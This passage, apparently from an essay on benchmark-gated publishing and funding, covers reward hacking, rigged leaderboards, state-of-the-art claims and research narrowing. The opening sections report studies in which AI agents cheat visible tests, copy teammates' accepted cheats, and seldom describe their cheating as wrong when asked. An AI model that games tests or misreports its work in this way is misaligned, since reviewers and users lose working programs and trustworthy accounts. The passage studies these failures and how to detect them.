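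Promising to publish or fund work that passes a benchmark may itself encourage cheating. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking in AI Agent Swarms*, Vaid (2026) ran 17 experiments with 20,111 agents based on six leading models. When he told agents that work passing the visible tests would be accepted, 33% cheated in the first round, before they had seen any other agent's work. A journal that publishes its benchmark and passing threshold makes almost the same promise to authors and their agents.

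Cheating also spread from agent to agent. Among agents that had seen a teammate's cheat accepted, 94% cheated too. When agents were later given a new problem and no record of other agents' work, 70% of those that had earlier seen an accepted cheat cheated again, compared with 32% of those that had seen an empty record. Most agents copied a cheat even when it was labelled as rejected.

Journals publish programs so that others can build on them, and more of those people now use agents. An undetected cheat in a published program could therefore reappear in later submissions. Publishing the code of failed entries would make a gate more transparent, but it could also spread cheats in this way. In Vaid's experiments, though, the agents worked from a shared record on the same or similar problems, and an agent that reads a journal's archive may behave differently.

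A stricter threshold can increase the share of admitted programs that passed by cheating. Suppose 5% of agent-written programs would pass by cheating however strict the journal's threshold was. If the threshold is easy and another 50% pass without cheating, 5 of every 55 admitted programs cheated, or 9%. If it is so hard that only 10% pass without cheating, the share is 5 of every 15, or a third.

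Asking authors to have their agents declare any cheating would not be a reliable check. When AISI, the UK government's AI Security Institute, asked models directly, the models described what they had done as wrong less than half the time, in some cases perhaps because they had misunderstood the rules. It would be safer to run the program on new cases that neither the authors nor their agents had access to, and to have someone read the code. In the study of DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge, it was human readers who caught the faulty software repairs.

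### From a working program to progress

Even if every program that passes does its task properly, a journal that wants to publish advances has to know whether the result holds beyond the benchmark. ImageNet is encouraging because its rankings have held up on new images, even though the exact scores have not. Freiesleben and Zezulka also cite a study of six learning algorithms that had each raised scores on ImageNet. When researchers trained them on a different collection of images, called ImageNot, the improvements were similar.

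Small differences on ImageNet are harder to interpret. Each image has one official label, but about 20% of the images could reasonably have several, so the ImageNet contest let a program make five guesses and counted any match as correct. For a picture labeled "miniature schnauzer", the guesses "miniature schnauzer, tiger, pirate, shovel, fan" would be marked correct. If another picture with that label shows a dog on a street, a program that guesses two other kinds of schnauzer, a mailbox, a street sign and an Irish terrier would be marked wrong, although all five guesses are plausible. When experts gave the images several labels each, the gaps between programs narrowed. A program that beat the record by half a point might just have been better at guessing which label the dataset's makers had picked.

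The choice of data can mislead in a similar way. Suppose a benchmark for long-range forecasts consists of nine datasets, eight of which follow a strong daily rhythm, like electricity use or road traffic. A program that has learned only to repeat that rhythm could rank first. It would be useful to a power company, and it would score about as well on new data of the same kind. But a paper that presented it as an advance in forecasting would mislead anyone who wanted to predict exchange rates, which have no such rhythm.

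Authors can make this worse by choosing which datasets to report. Oh's *Position*, a 2026 paper on state-of-the-art claims, cites research showing that selective reporting would let the vast majority of forecasting methods claim to be the best. Such claims are common. At major AI conferences between 2021 and 2025, often more than 30% of published papers used the phrase "state-of-the-art" in their abstracts.

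### When a record is only an average

Oh argues that when a program is called the best on a benchmark, readers take this to mean more than the usual evidence shows. Most benchmarks combine several tasks, and the program with the highest average gets that label. Readers may also assume that it won by a meaningful margin, won on most of the tasks, and would still be first without one or two of the datasets, but the average doesn't show any of this.

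In the invented example below, three route planners are tested on five kinds of map. Each score is the percentage of maps on which the planner's route was within 5% of the best known route. A planner's win rate is the share of its ten head-to-head comparisons that it wins, one against each of its two rivals on each kind of map.

| Maps | Courier | Polder | Tram |
|---|---|---|---|
| City centre | 69 | 76 | 75 |
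| Motorway | 95 | 70 | 76 |
| Suburb | 69 | 70 | 75 |
| Village | 68 | 72 | 50 |
| Mountain | 69 | 71 | 52 |
| Mean | 74.0 | 71.8 | 65.6 |
| Median | 69 | 71 | 75 |
| Win rate | 40% | 70% | 40% |

Courier has the best mean, Tram the best median and Polder the best win rate, so each ranks first by a respectable measure. If a journal required papers to beat the state of the art, its choice of measure would decide which of the three it published.

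Oh proposes three simple checks on such a result. The first compares the average lead with how much the lead varies from task to task. If $\bar{\delta}$ is the mean difference between two programs' scores and $s_\delta$ is the standard deviation of those differences, then

$$d = \frac{\bar{\delta}}{s_\delta}.$$

Courier leads Polder by 2.2 points on average, but the differences range from −7 to +25, with a standard deviation of about 13. Dividing the average difference by the standard deviation gives an effect size, $d$, of 0.17. By convention, 0.2 counts as a small effect, and Oh treats anything up to that as negligible. The next check is whether the leader wins on more than 60% of the tasks, and Courier wins on only one of the five. The last is whether the leader stays ahead when up to a fifth of the tasks are removed. Courier fails this too, because Polder is ahead without the motorway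 maps.

Oh applied the checks to ten public leaderboards in language, vision, audio and other fields, comparing up to 20 leading models on each. In more than half of the comparisons, the model with the better average failed at least one check. On MMLU, a test of knowledge in 57 subjects, failures were most common among the top ten models, where people claim records. The failure rate was about the same with seven subjects as with 57.

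The thresholds are conventions, and a model has three chances to fail, so the design of the checks partly explains the high failure rate. But when Oh relaxed the thresholds one at a time, over 30% of the MMLU comparisons still failed. The figures cover all pairs of leading models, not just a record-holder and its closest rival, so they don't measure the share of published claims that are false. Oh doesn't think a failed check should disqualify a paper. He wants conferences to get authors to describe their results more modestly, which would require no new experiments. This would suit reviewers who judge a paper by its claims, but it would be little help to a journal whose rule is to accept the paper with the highest average score.

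### How hard a ranking is to rig

The rule for combining task results also affects how easily a developer can rig a benchmark. In *How Hard Is It to Rig a Benchmark?*, Gordienko, Schollmeyer and colleagues (2026) treat a benchmark as an election in which each task is a voter that ranks the programs. A developer who trains a program on a task's test data is in effect bribing that voter. They calculated how many tasks a developer would have to train on in this way to take first place.

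In the example, Tram scores only 50 on village maps. If its developers trained it on those test maps until it scored 100, its mean would rise to 75.6 and it would overtake Courier. If programs were ranked by win rate, the same improvement would only tie it with Polder, because a large margin on one kind of map counts no more than a narrow one. Tram would have to start winning on a second kind of map to come first outright.

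Real benchmarks show a similar pattern. The table gives the share of a benchmark's tasks that a typical model would need to train on to rank first. The MMLU results cover 22 models, and the results for BIG-Bench Hard, a set of 24 reasoning tasks, cover 4,507 models.

| Rule | MMLU | BIG-Bench Hard |
|---|---|---|
| Mean score | 28% | 54% |
| Median score | 40% | 50% |
| Majority of tasks against each rival | 51% | 50% |
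| Mean win rate | 78% | 92% |

Gordienko and colleagues assume that training on a task gives a perfect score on it and doesn't lower scores on other tasks. Real training would usually achieve less, so developers would probably need more tasks than the table suggests. A typical model starts well below first place, though. A developer whose program is already close to first place needs far fewer tasks, and a journal that requires record scores would receive many such programs.

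Win rate depends on which other programs are in the comparison, so adding a third program can reverse the order of two whose scores have not changed. A journal would have to fix the list of rivals in advance. Otherwise, an author could fail because of someone else's entry. HELM, a project that runs many language model tests, at first ranked models by win rate, but partly for this reason it used the mean score instead in a newer benchmark in 2025.

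A threshold can avoid ranking. If the journal required at least 65% on every kind of map, Courier and Polder would pass and Tram would fail, whatever their averages. But someone would still have to decide that a planner that does poorly in villages is not worth publishing. SV-COMP's heavy penalties for wrong answers also depend on someone deciding which failures matter.

### Repairing the test

People who favour requiring a benchmark pass can fairly answer that referees would miss most of these faults too. METR's maintainers knew their projects far better than a referee usually knows a submitted program, yet they turned down about a third of the human patches that the same projects had previously accepted. Many referees never run the program. A referee's mistake affects one paper and is hard to trace, whereas anyone with access to a faulty test can find the fault, and fixing it helps everyone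 who takes the test afterwards. OpenAI could count the bad tasks in SWE-bench Verified because the tests were open to inspection.

Inspection is also getting cheaper. OpenAI says that AI models can now find flaws in benchmarks that would recently have been too costly to look for. In its second audit, human reviewers agreed about the type of flaw in 74% of the tasks that the AI agents had flagged as broken. Some tests can also detect cheating automatically. *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (Efroni, 2026) adapts a leading benchmark of coding tasks by adding opportunities to cheat that leave a reliable trace when an agent takes one. This catches only the kinds of cheating that the designer planned for, but it does not depend on a reviewer's opinion.

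Benchmarks can be slow to repair, as SWE-bench shows. The original appeared in 2023. A repaired version, SWE-bench Verified, followed in August 2024, after three experts had reviewed each of 1,699 problems and kept 500. OpenAI abandoned it 18 months later and recommended a replacement, which then turned out to be about 30% broken. During that time, a journal that required a passing score on these benchmarks would have rejected some papers because their programs used a different function name from the one the tests expected.

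A journal could keep the programs it rejects and rerun them whenever it repairs the test. This would take little work and give wrongly rejected authors a second chance, though perhaps two years late. The journal would also need to decide what to do about published papers whose programs no longer pass.

Open inspection also conflicts with keeping test items secret. When OpenAI stopped using SWE-bench Verified, it pointed to GDPval, a different kind of benchmark, as a better approach. Professionals write GDPval's tasks privately and trained reviewers grade the answers, which OpenAI admits takes a lot of resources. A journal that copied this approach would have to pay specialists to judge each program, which is the work that a benchmark requirement was supposed to save.

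## Whether a performance requirement narrows research

A new kind of program usually does worse at first than an established kind that people have spent years improving. A journal that accepts only programs that beat the state of the art may therefore reject the new kind before anyone has had time to improve it. Better test items would not prevent this, because the new program is in fact worse at that stage.

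### A planner that starts behind

Suppose two groups write route planners for the delivery benchmark, on which the best published program averages 39 kilometres and the nearest-address rule averages 47. One planner, Harbour, refines the best published program, while the other, Kite, uses a completely new method. Each group then spends three years improving its planner, with these average route lengths in kilometres.

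| Version | Harbour | Kite |
|---|---|---|
| First | 38.8 | 44.0 |
| After one year | 38.6 | 42.0 |
| After two years | 38.4 | 40.0 |
| After three years | 38.2 | 38.0 |

A strict gate that requires a new record accepts all four versions of Harbour, and each one sets a higher standard for Kite to meet. It rejects Kite until Kite has had three years of improvements. By then Kite's developers may have given up and started refining Harbour, which produces a paper every year. A lenient gate that only requires a planner to beat the nearest-address rule accepts both planners immediately, so other groups can read about Kite and help improve it.

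If both planners improve steadily, the number of years until Kite catches up is

$$t = \frac{\text{gap between the first versions}}{\text{difference in yearly improvement}} = \frac{44.0 - 38.8}{2.0 - 0.2} \approx 2.9.$$

A test of the first versions measures the gap of 5.2 kilometres but cannot measure the yearly improvement that makes Kite worth publishing.

The lenient gate can also waste people's time. It might accept 19 other planners that start at 44 kilometres and never get below 43, since nobody can tell them from Kite by their first scores. If 1,000 people each waste 20 minutes on each of the 19, they lose about 6,300 hours, or between three and four years of one person's work. Kite could easily be worth that to delivery companies. But if only one newcomer in 2,000 turned out like Kite, people would lose about a hundred times as many hours to find it, and an editor doesn't know the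 true proportion.

### The argument from speech recognition

Most of the historical evidence for shared tests comes from speech recognition, and some researchers in that field made this objection in the 1990s. Speech researchers usually pursued whatever lowered the word error rate. Bourlard (1995), in *Towards increasing speech recognition error rates*, argued that this strategy looks sensible but often suppresses innovation. Bourlard, Hermansky and Morgan (1996) published a journal article under the same title.

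Bourlard argued that researchers had tuned the leading methods for years, until they reached a local minimum, where any small change raises the error rate even if a very different design would lower it. Almost any really new approach to speech recognition would therefore raise the error rate at first, and Bourlard thought the field would have to accept that if it wanted to solve its remaining problems.

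In *Position*, a paper for the International Conference on Machine Learning, Lotfi, Iranmanesh and colleagues (2026) extend the argument to ideas whose eventual use nobody foresaw. Biologists call it exaptation when a trait that evolved for one purpose comes to serve another, as when some bones in the jaws of early mammals became part of the middle ear. Lotfi and colleagues think ideas often become useful in this way, but only if they survive until somebody finds the new use. They call the damage that benchmark-centred evaluation does to such ideas an "exaptation tax."

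One of their examples is backpropagation, the procedure used to train nearly all neural networks. Its mathematical core first appeared in a 1970 Finnish master's thesis about rounding errors. The thesis didn't mention neural networks, so nobody could have set a neural network benchmark for it to pass.

A requirement to beat the state of the art would also have excluded the 2014 paper that introduced generative adversarial networks, in which one neural network produces images and a second tries to tell them from real ones. The paper did not claim that its images were better than those of existing methods, and one conference reviewer doubted that it was strong enough. The conference accepted it, and it became one of the most cited papers in machine learning.

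These ideas all succeeded in the end, so they can't show that benchmarks destroyed any, as Lotfi and colleagues acknowledge. A journal also published the long short-term memory network, a design for handling sequences such as speech, in 1997. Few people cited it for about a decade, while the field preferred other methods, but it was in print when researchers returned to it.

Lotfi and colleagues reply that conservationists protect species without knowing which of them will prove essential. This comparison is a reason to want some variety, but an editor can't use it to decide how many weak programs to publish for the sake of one good one.

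### Concentration on a few datasets

Two studies have tried to measure narrowing directly. In *Reduced, Reused and Recycled*, Koch, Denton and colleagues (2021) used Papers With Code, a public catalogue that records which datasets machine learning papers use. They examined 26,691 papers on 133 tasks, such as face recognition, to see how evenly each task's papers were distributed across the available datasets.

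Their measure was the Gini coefficient, which economists use for inequality of income. If a task has $n$ datasets, papers use dataset $i$ a total of $x_i$ times, and the average is $\bar{x}$, then the version they used is

$$G = \frac{\sum_{i}\sum_{j} |x_i - x_j|}{2n(n-1)\,\bar{x}}.$$

The Gini coefficient is 0 if papers use every dataset equally and 1 if they all use the same one. Suppose a task has five datasets, and papers use them 12, 3, 3, 1 and 1 times. The differences between all the pairs, counted in both directions, add up to 96, and the average use is 4, so the coefficient is $96/160$, or 0.60. The median across tasks in 2020 was also 0.60.

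After adjusting for the size and age of each task, Koch and colleagues estimated that the coefficient rose by 0.113 between 2015 and 2020. Concentration grew less in language tasks, and whether it grew there at all depended on how they set up the statistical model. Across all tasks, datasets from twelve institutions accounted for more than half of the recorded uses.

Researchers often used a well-known dataset even when it came from a different task. They tested their programs on data made for image generation in only about 7% of papers on that task. Koch and colleagues suggest that authors gain credibility by competing on a widely recognized dataset, even if a more specific one would suit their problem better. A journal that required one benchmark for each task would add to this tendency, since every author would have to use that benchmark.

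The study measures variety in datasets, however, and many different methods could compete on one dataset. Koch and colleagues also think some concentration is healthy, because researchers need to work on the same data for a while to learn whether it is a good test. They did not compare journals with different admission rules, so their figures don't show how much a performance requirement would add to this concentration.

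### Concentration on one method

Koch and Peterson (2024), in *From Protoscience to Epistemic Monoculture*, studied the methods used in AI research. They interviewed 45 people who had worked in the field or overseen it, and searched about 90,000 papers from 14 conferences between 1993 and 2018 for keywords belonging to five approaches. Work on deep learning, which uses neural networks with many layers, rose sharply in 2013, while the number of papers on each of the other approaches stayed about level. Because the whole field was growing fast, the other approaches' shares of it shrank.

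They argue that benchmarks helped cause this. A state-of-the-art result had gradually become necessary, though not sufficient, for acceptance at major machine learning conferences. The safest plan for a researcher was therefore to make a small improvement to the best existing program, which was a deep learning program. Reviewers did make exceptions, as they did for the 2014 paper on generative adversarial networks, but a formal requirement would have prevented this.

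A simpler explanation for the same figures is that researchers adopted deep learning because it was better. Astronomers' methods also became less varied when photography replaced drawing by hand, and few people would call that a loss. Koch and Peterson reply that deep learning is better only in accuracy. It needs more data and electricity than several of the older methods, and its answers are harder to explain. Earlier papers often included a graph of accuracy against the number of training examples, which favored methods that learned from few examples. Tables that report only accuracy have largely replaced those graphs.

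### Pressure from reviewers

In *The Trust Paradox*, Sadeghi, Crisan and Lin (2026) asked eight computer scientists how rankings of language models affect their work. All three who worked on language processing said that reviewers expect comparisons with state-of-the-art models. The two who studied how people use computers did not feel this pressure, and one of them said that papers in the field can use older models. The two who worked on computer systems and privacy did not feel it either. They said that their fields judge work by theoretical guarantees, such as a proof that a program reveals no more than a certain amount of private data.

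The interviews covered eight people, six of them students, so they can show that such pressure exists but not how common it is. The researchers also described pressure to compare, which is milder than a requirement to win. One language researcher had responded by looking for subjects that leaderboards covered badly, reasoning that new research came from those subjects.

Vivalt, in *On Benchmarks*, expects that in the social sciences, too, some researchers will move to topics without benchmarks once benchmarks affect publication. This could spread research over more topics while making the work on each established topic more uniform. The strictest requirement would prevent this move, since work on a topic without a benchmark could never pass one.

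Language research also showed the weakest trend towards concentration in the dataset study. The two studies cover different years and measure different things, but together they are a reason to doubt that pressure from reviewers always narrows a field.

### When a test helps an unfashionable idea

Neural networks are the main example of an idea that benchmarks first held back and later rescued. By the early 2000s most machine learning researchers preferred other methods, partly because neural networks were slow and awkward to train. In 2012 a neural network called AlexNet won the ImageNet contest by more than ten percentage points. According to Koch and Peterson, its design was almost the same as a 1989 network's. The older network had about 10,000 adjustable numbers and AlexNet had 60 million, which its developers could train because they used graphics cards made for video games.

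Researchers changed their minds quickly. *Persistence Paradox in Dynamic Science* (2025) notes that advocates of neural networks founded ICLR, a conference devoted to deep learning, the next year. Andrew Gordon Wilson, interviewed in *Perspectives on the State and Future of Deep Learning* (2023), recalls a stigma around deep learning. He thinks that without a striking result on a benchmark everyone understood, acceptance might have taken many more years or might never have come.

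Something similar had happened in speech recognition. Linguists had dismissed hidden Markov models, which treat speech as a chain of probable steps, as "dumb engineering." In DARPA's first scored contest, in 1987, a program from the company BBN that used these models narrowly beat a Carnegie Mellon University system that relied on hand-written rules. Five more teams joined the next year, and the statistical program won decisively. Koch and Peterson report that the result surprised everyone involved. Referees who shared the linguists' opinion might well have rejected a paper about the program.

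Experts can narrow a field without a benchmark. In a 1969 book, Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert, two leaders of a rival school, dismissed most writing on early neural networks as scientifically worthless. The book included a proof that the simplest networks could not solve certain easy problems. Interest in neural networks collapsed and did not recover until the late 1980s. Networks with an extra layer can solve those problems, but the field had no shared test that researchers could have used to show this.

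But the ImageNet story supports holding contests more than it supports making publication or funding depend on a benchmark. AlexNet would have met a strict requirement in 2012, but its predecessors would have failed one for most of the decade before. They survived because a small group of researchers kept working on them and could publish the results. ImageNet was also a new test with 1.3 million labelled pictures, far more than earlier academic collections, and neural networks benefited more from large collections than rival methods did. On the smaller tests of 2005, neural networks might have looked no better than those methods.

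### Tests or money

The history of AI suggests that shared tests alone do not make a field uniform. AI adopted them in 1987, and the field did not become uniform for another 25 years. In between, researchers worked on decision trees, support vector machines, several kinds of probability model and neural networks, each of which was popular for a time. Koch and Peterson think that this variety lasted because reviewers still cared about theory and simplicity as well as accuracy, and because computers were too weak for any one method to gain a large lead. Around 2012, large datasets and cheap graphics processors made such a lead possible.

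Money then widened the gap. Koch and Peterson report that the US government spent more than $6 billion on AI research in 2022, while Google, Microsoft and Meta spent at least $20 billion. A scientist at Apple told them that adding data and computing power is the easiest path because the improvement is guaranteed, while nobody can predict an intellectual breakthrough. Lotfi and colleagues cite an analysis of about 110,000 papers which found that the range of topics in AI had stopped growing and that companies' research was less varied than universities'. They accept that benchmarks are not the only cause.

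A strict performance requirement would increase the advantage of having more computing power. Suppose every doubling of computing power cuts a program's errors by 5%. A company with 64 times as much computing power as a university, or six more doublings, would make about 26% fewer errors with the same method. The university's method would have to make about 26% fewer errors than the company's on equal machines just to tie. One researcher interviewed by Sadeghi and colleagues had faced a similar problem when reviewers asked why a study had not used a larger model, which the researcher could not afford to run.

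Hardt defends benchmarks in *The emerging science of machine learning benchmarks*, but is particularly persuaded by the complaint that they give big technology companies a structural advantage. But shared data also help poorer groups, as Koch and colleagues point out, because a rich institution pays to collect and label the examples and everyone else can use them. A student who could never have collected and labelled a million images could still enter the ImageNet contest.

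The two causes are also hard to separate because each strengthened the other. *The Social Structure of Scientific Evaluation*, a later paper on the same history, argues that benchmarks favoured deep learning for its accuracy, and that deep learning then made the field more dependent on benchmarks, because reviewers had no other way to judge such opaque programs. To measure the effect of a requirement alone, someone would have to compare similar journals with and without one, or follow a journal before and after adoption. On the present evidence, a strict requirement would probably narrow a field mainly where extra computing power reliably improves the score. A lenient one would do much less harm, since a good idea tested on a cheap machine could still pass.

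### Ways to let new methods through

The simplest remedy is the lenient gate that accepted Kite, but its baseline has to stay simple. If the editor replaced the nearest-address rule with a well-tuned program that averages 42 kilometres, Kite would not pass for more than a year. Vivalt suggests a use for old benchmarks. Once nearly every serious program does well on a benchmark, it no longer shows which is best, but it can still serve as a minimum standard. The first versions of some new ideas would fail even that standard.

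A journal could instead use several benchmarks and accept a program that does well on any of them. Kite might need only 50 maps to learn from while Harbour needs 5,000, and a test of learning speed would show this. But a weak program would get more chances to pass by luck, as it would if its authors resubmitted it every year. Lotfi and colleagues propose a version with human judges, in which one ranking favours novelty and another favours benchmark performance, and the conference publishes the top papers from each.

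An editor could also ask what a new method adds to the old one. In *Reducing errors by increasing the error rate*, Morgan, Ellis and colleagues describe a speech recognizer that combines a new way of representing sound with conventional models, so the new part does not have to work on its own. This is easy to test with route planners by running both programs and keeping the shorter route for each map. If Kite's route is 4 kilometres shorter on 30 of the 200 maps, the average falls from 39.0 to 38.4, a new record, even though Kite alone is far behind.

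Keeping the better of two programs' routes on each map cannot make the average worse, so almost any second program would seem to help a little. The fair comparison is with running the old program twice from different starting points. This remedy appeals to people who like objective tests because it finds some promising new methods without relying on anyone's opinion, but it would miss a method that is currently worse on every map.

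A separate route for theory and negative results would help work that produces no benchmark score. The ARC Prize already pays for papers separately from scores, and Hooker wanted journals to publish instructive failures. Lotfi and colleagues would protect exploratory work for a limited time and later check what became of it, while still requiring it to be rigorous or original. But if hiring committees treat the separate route as second-class, ambitious researchers will avoid it. Otherwise, every author whose program fails the benchmark will try it, and referees will again decide most cases.

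The last remedy is to scale the threshold to the authors' resources. A journal could give every program the same computing budget, or compare it only with programs that used about as much. Seven of the eight researchers whom Sadeghi and colleagues interviewed wanted leaderboards to show costs, which would make such comparisons easier. But authors often build on a model that a company trained at an undisclosed cost, and the journal would have to decide whether to count it. A low limit would also favor programs that need little computing power. AlexNet succeeded because it could use more computing power than its rivals, and a contest on small machines might have hidden that advantage.

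### Paying before there is a program

The problem is worse for a funder, because it has to decide before there is a first version of Kite to test, and a refusal may mean that nobody ever writes one. The funder could score the Kite group's previous program instead, but that program probably used the old approach, while the Harbour group can submit one that already holds the record.

Paying in stages doesn't fully solve this. If the funder paid for one year at a time and stopped if the planner had not beaten the record, Kite would lose its funding after the first year, two years before it overtakes Harbour. The funder could instead renew the grant if routes get at least 1 kilometre shorter each year. Kite would pass easily and Harbour would fail. But first versions often contain mistakes that are easy to fix, so a poor method may also improve quickly for a year or two and then stop. Applicants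 could even submit a deliberately bad first version to leave room for progress.

DARPA's early contests were less strict in practice than in design. According to Koch and Peterson, the program manager Allen Sears proposed in 1985 that the winner of each contest should get the grant, which, taken literally, is the strictest performance requirement of all. But the rule-based approach that lost in 1987 returned the next year.

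Before that, the agency had tried the opposite policy. From the 1960s it gave a few leading researchers at Carnegie Mellon, Stanford and MIT millions of dollars a year, with few conditions. Edward Feigenbaum, who belonged to this circle, recalled that students of its leading members were "in" and others were not. By the 1980s, some program managers lacked the expertise to judge the work, and guessed how a project was going from how nervous the speaker looked. So a funder that drops scores altogether may also fund a narrow group.

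A funder can award most grants on test results and set aside a fixed share for approaches that have no good score yet. If each of these approaches has an independent 5% chance of overtaking the established one, a funder that backs only one will fail 19 times out of 20, while backing twenty gives about a 64% chance that at least one succeeds. The funder should still expect about 19 of the twenty to fail, and should explain this to whoever provides the money before the first results arrive.
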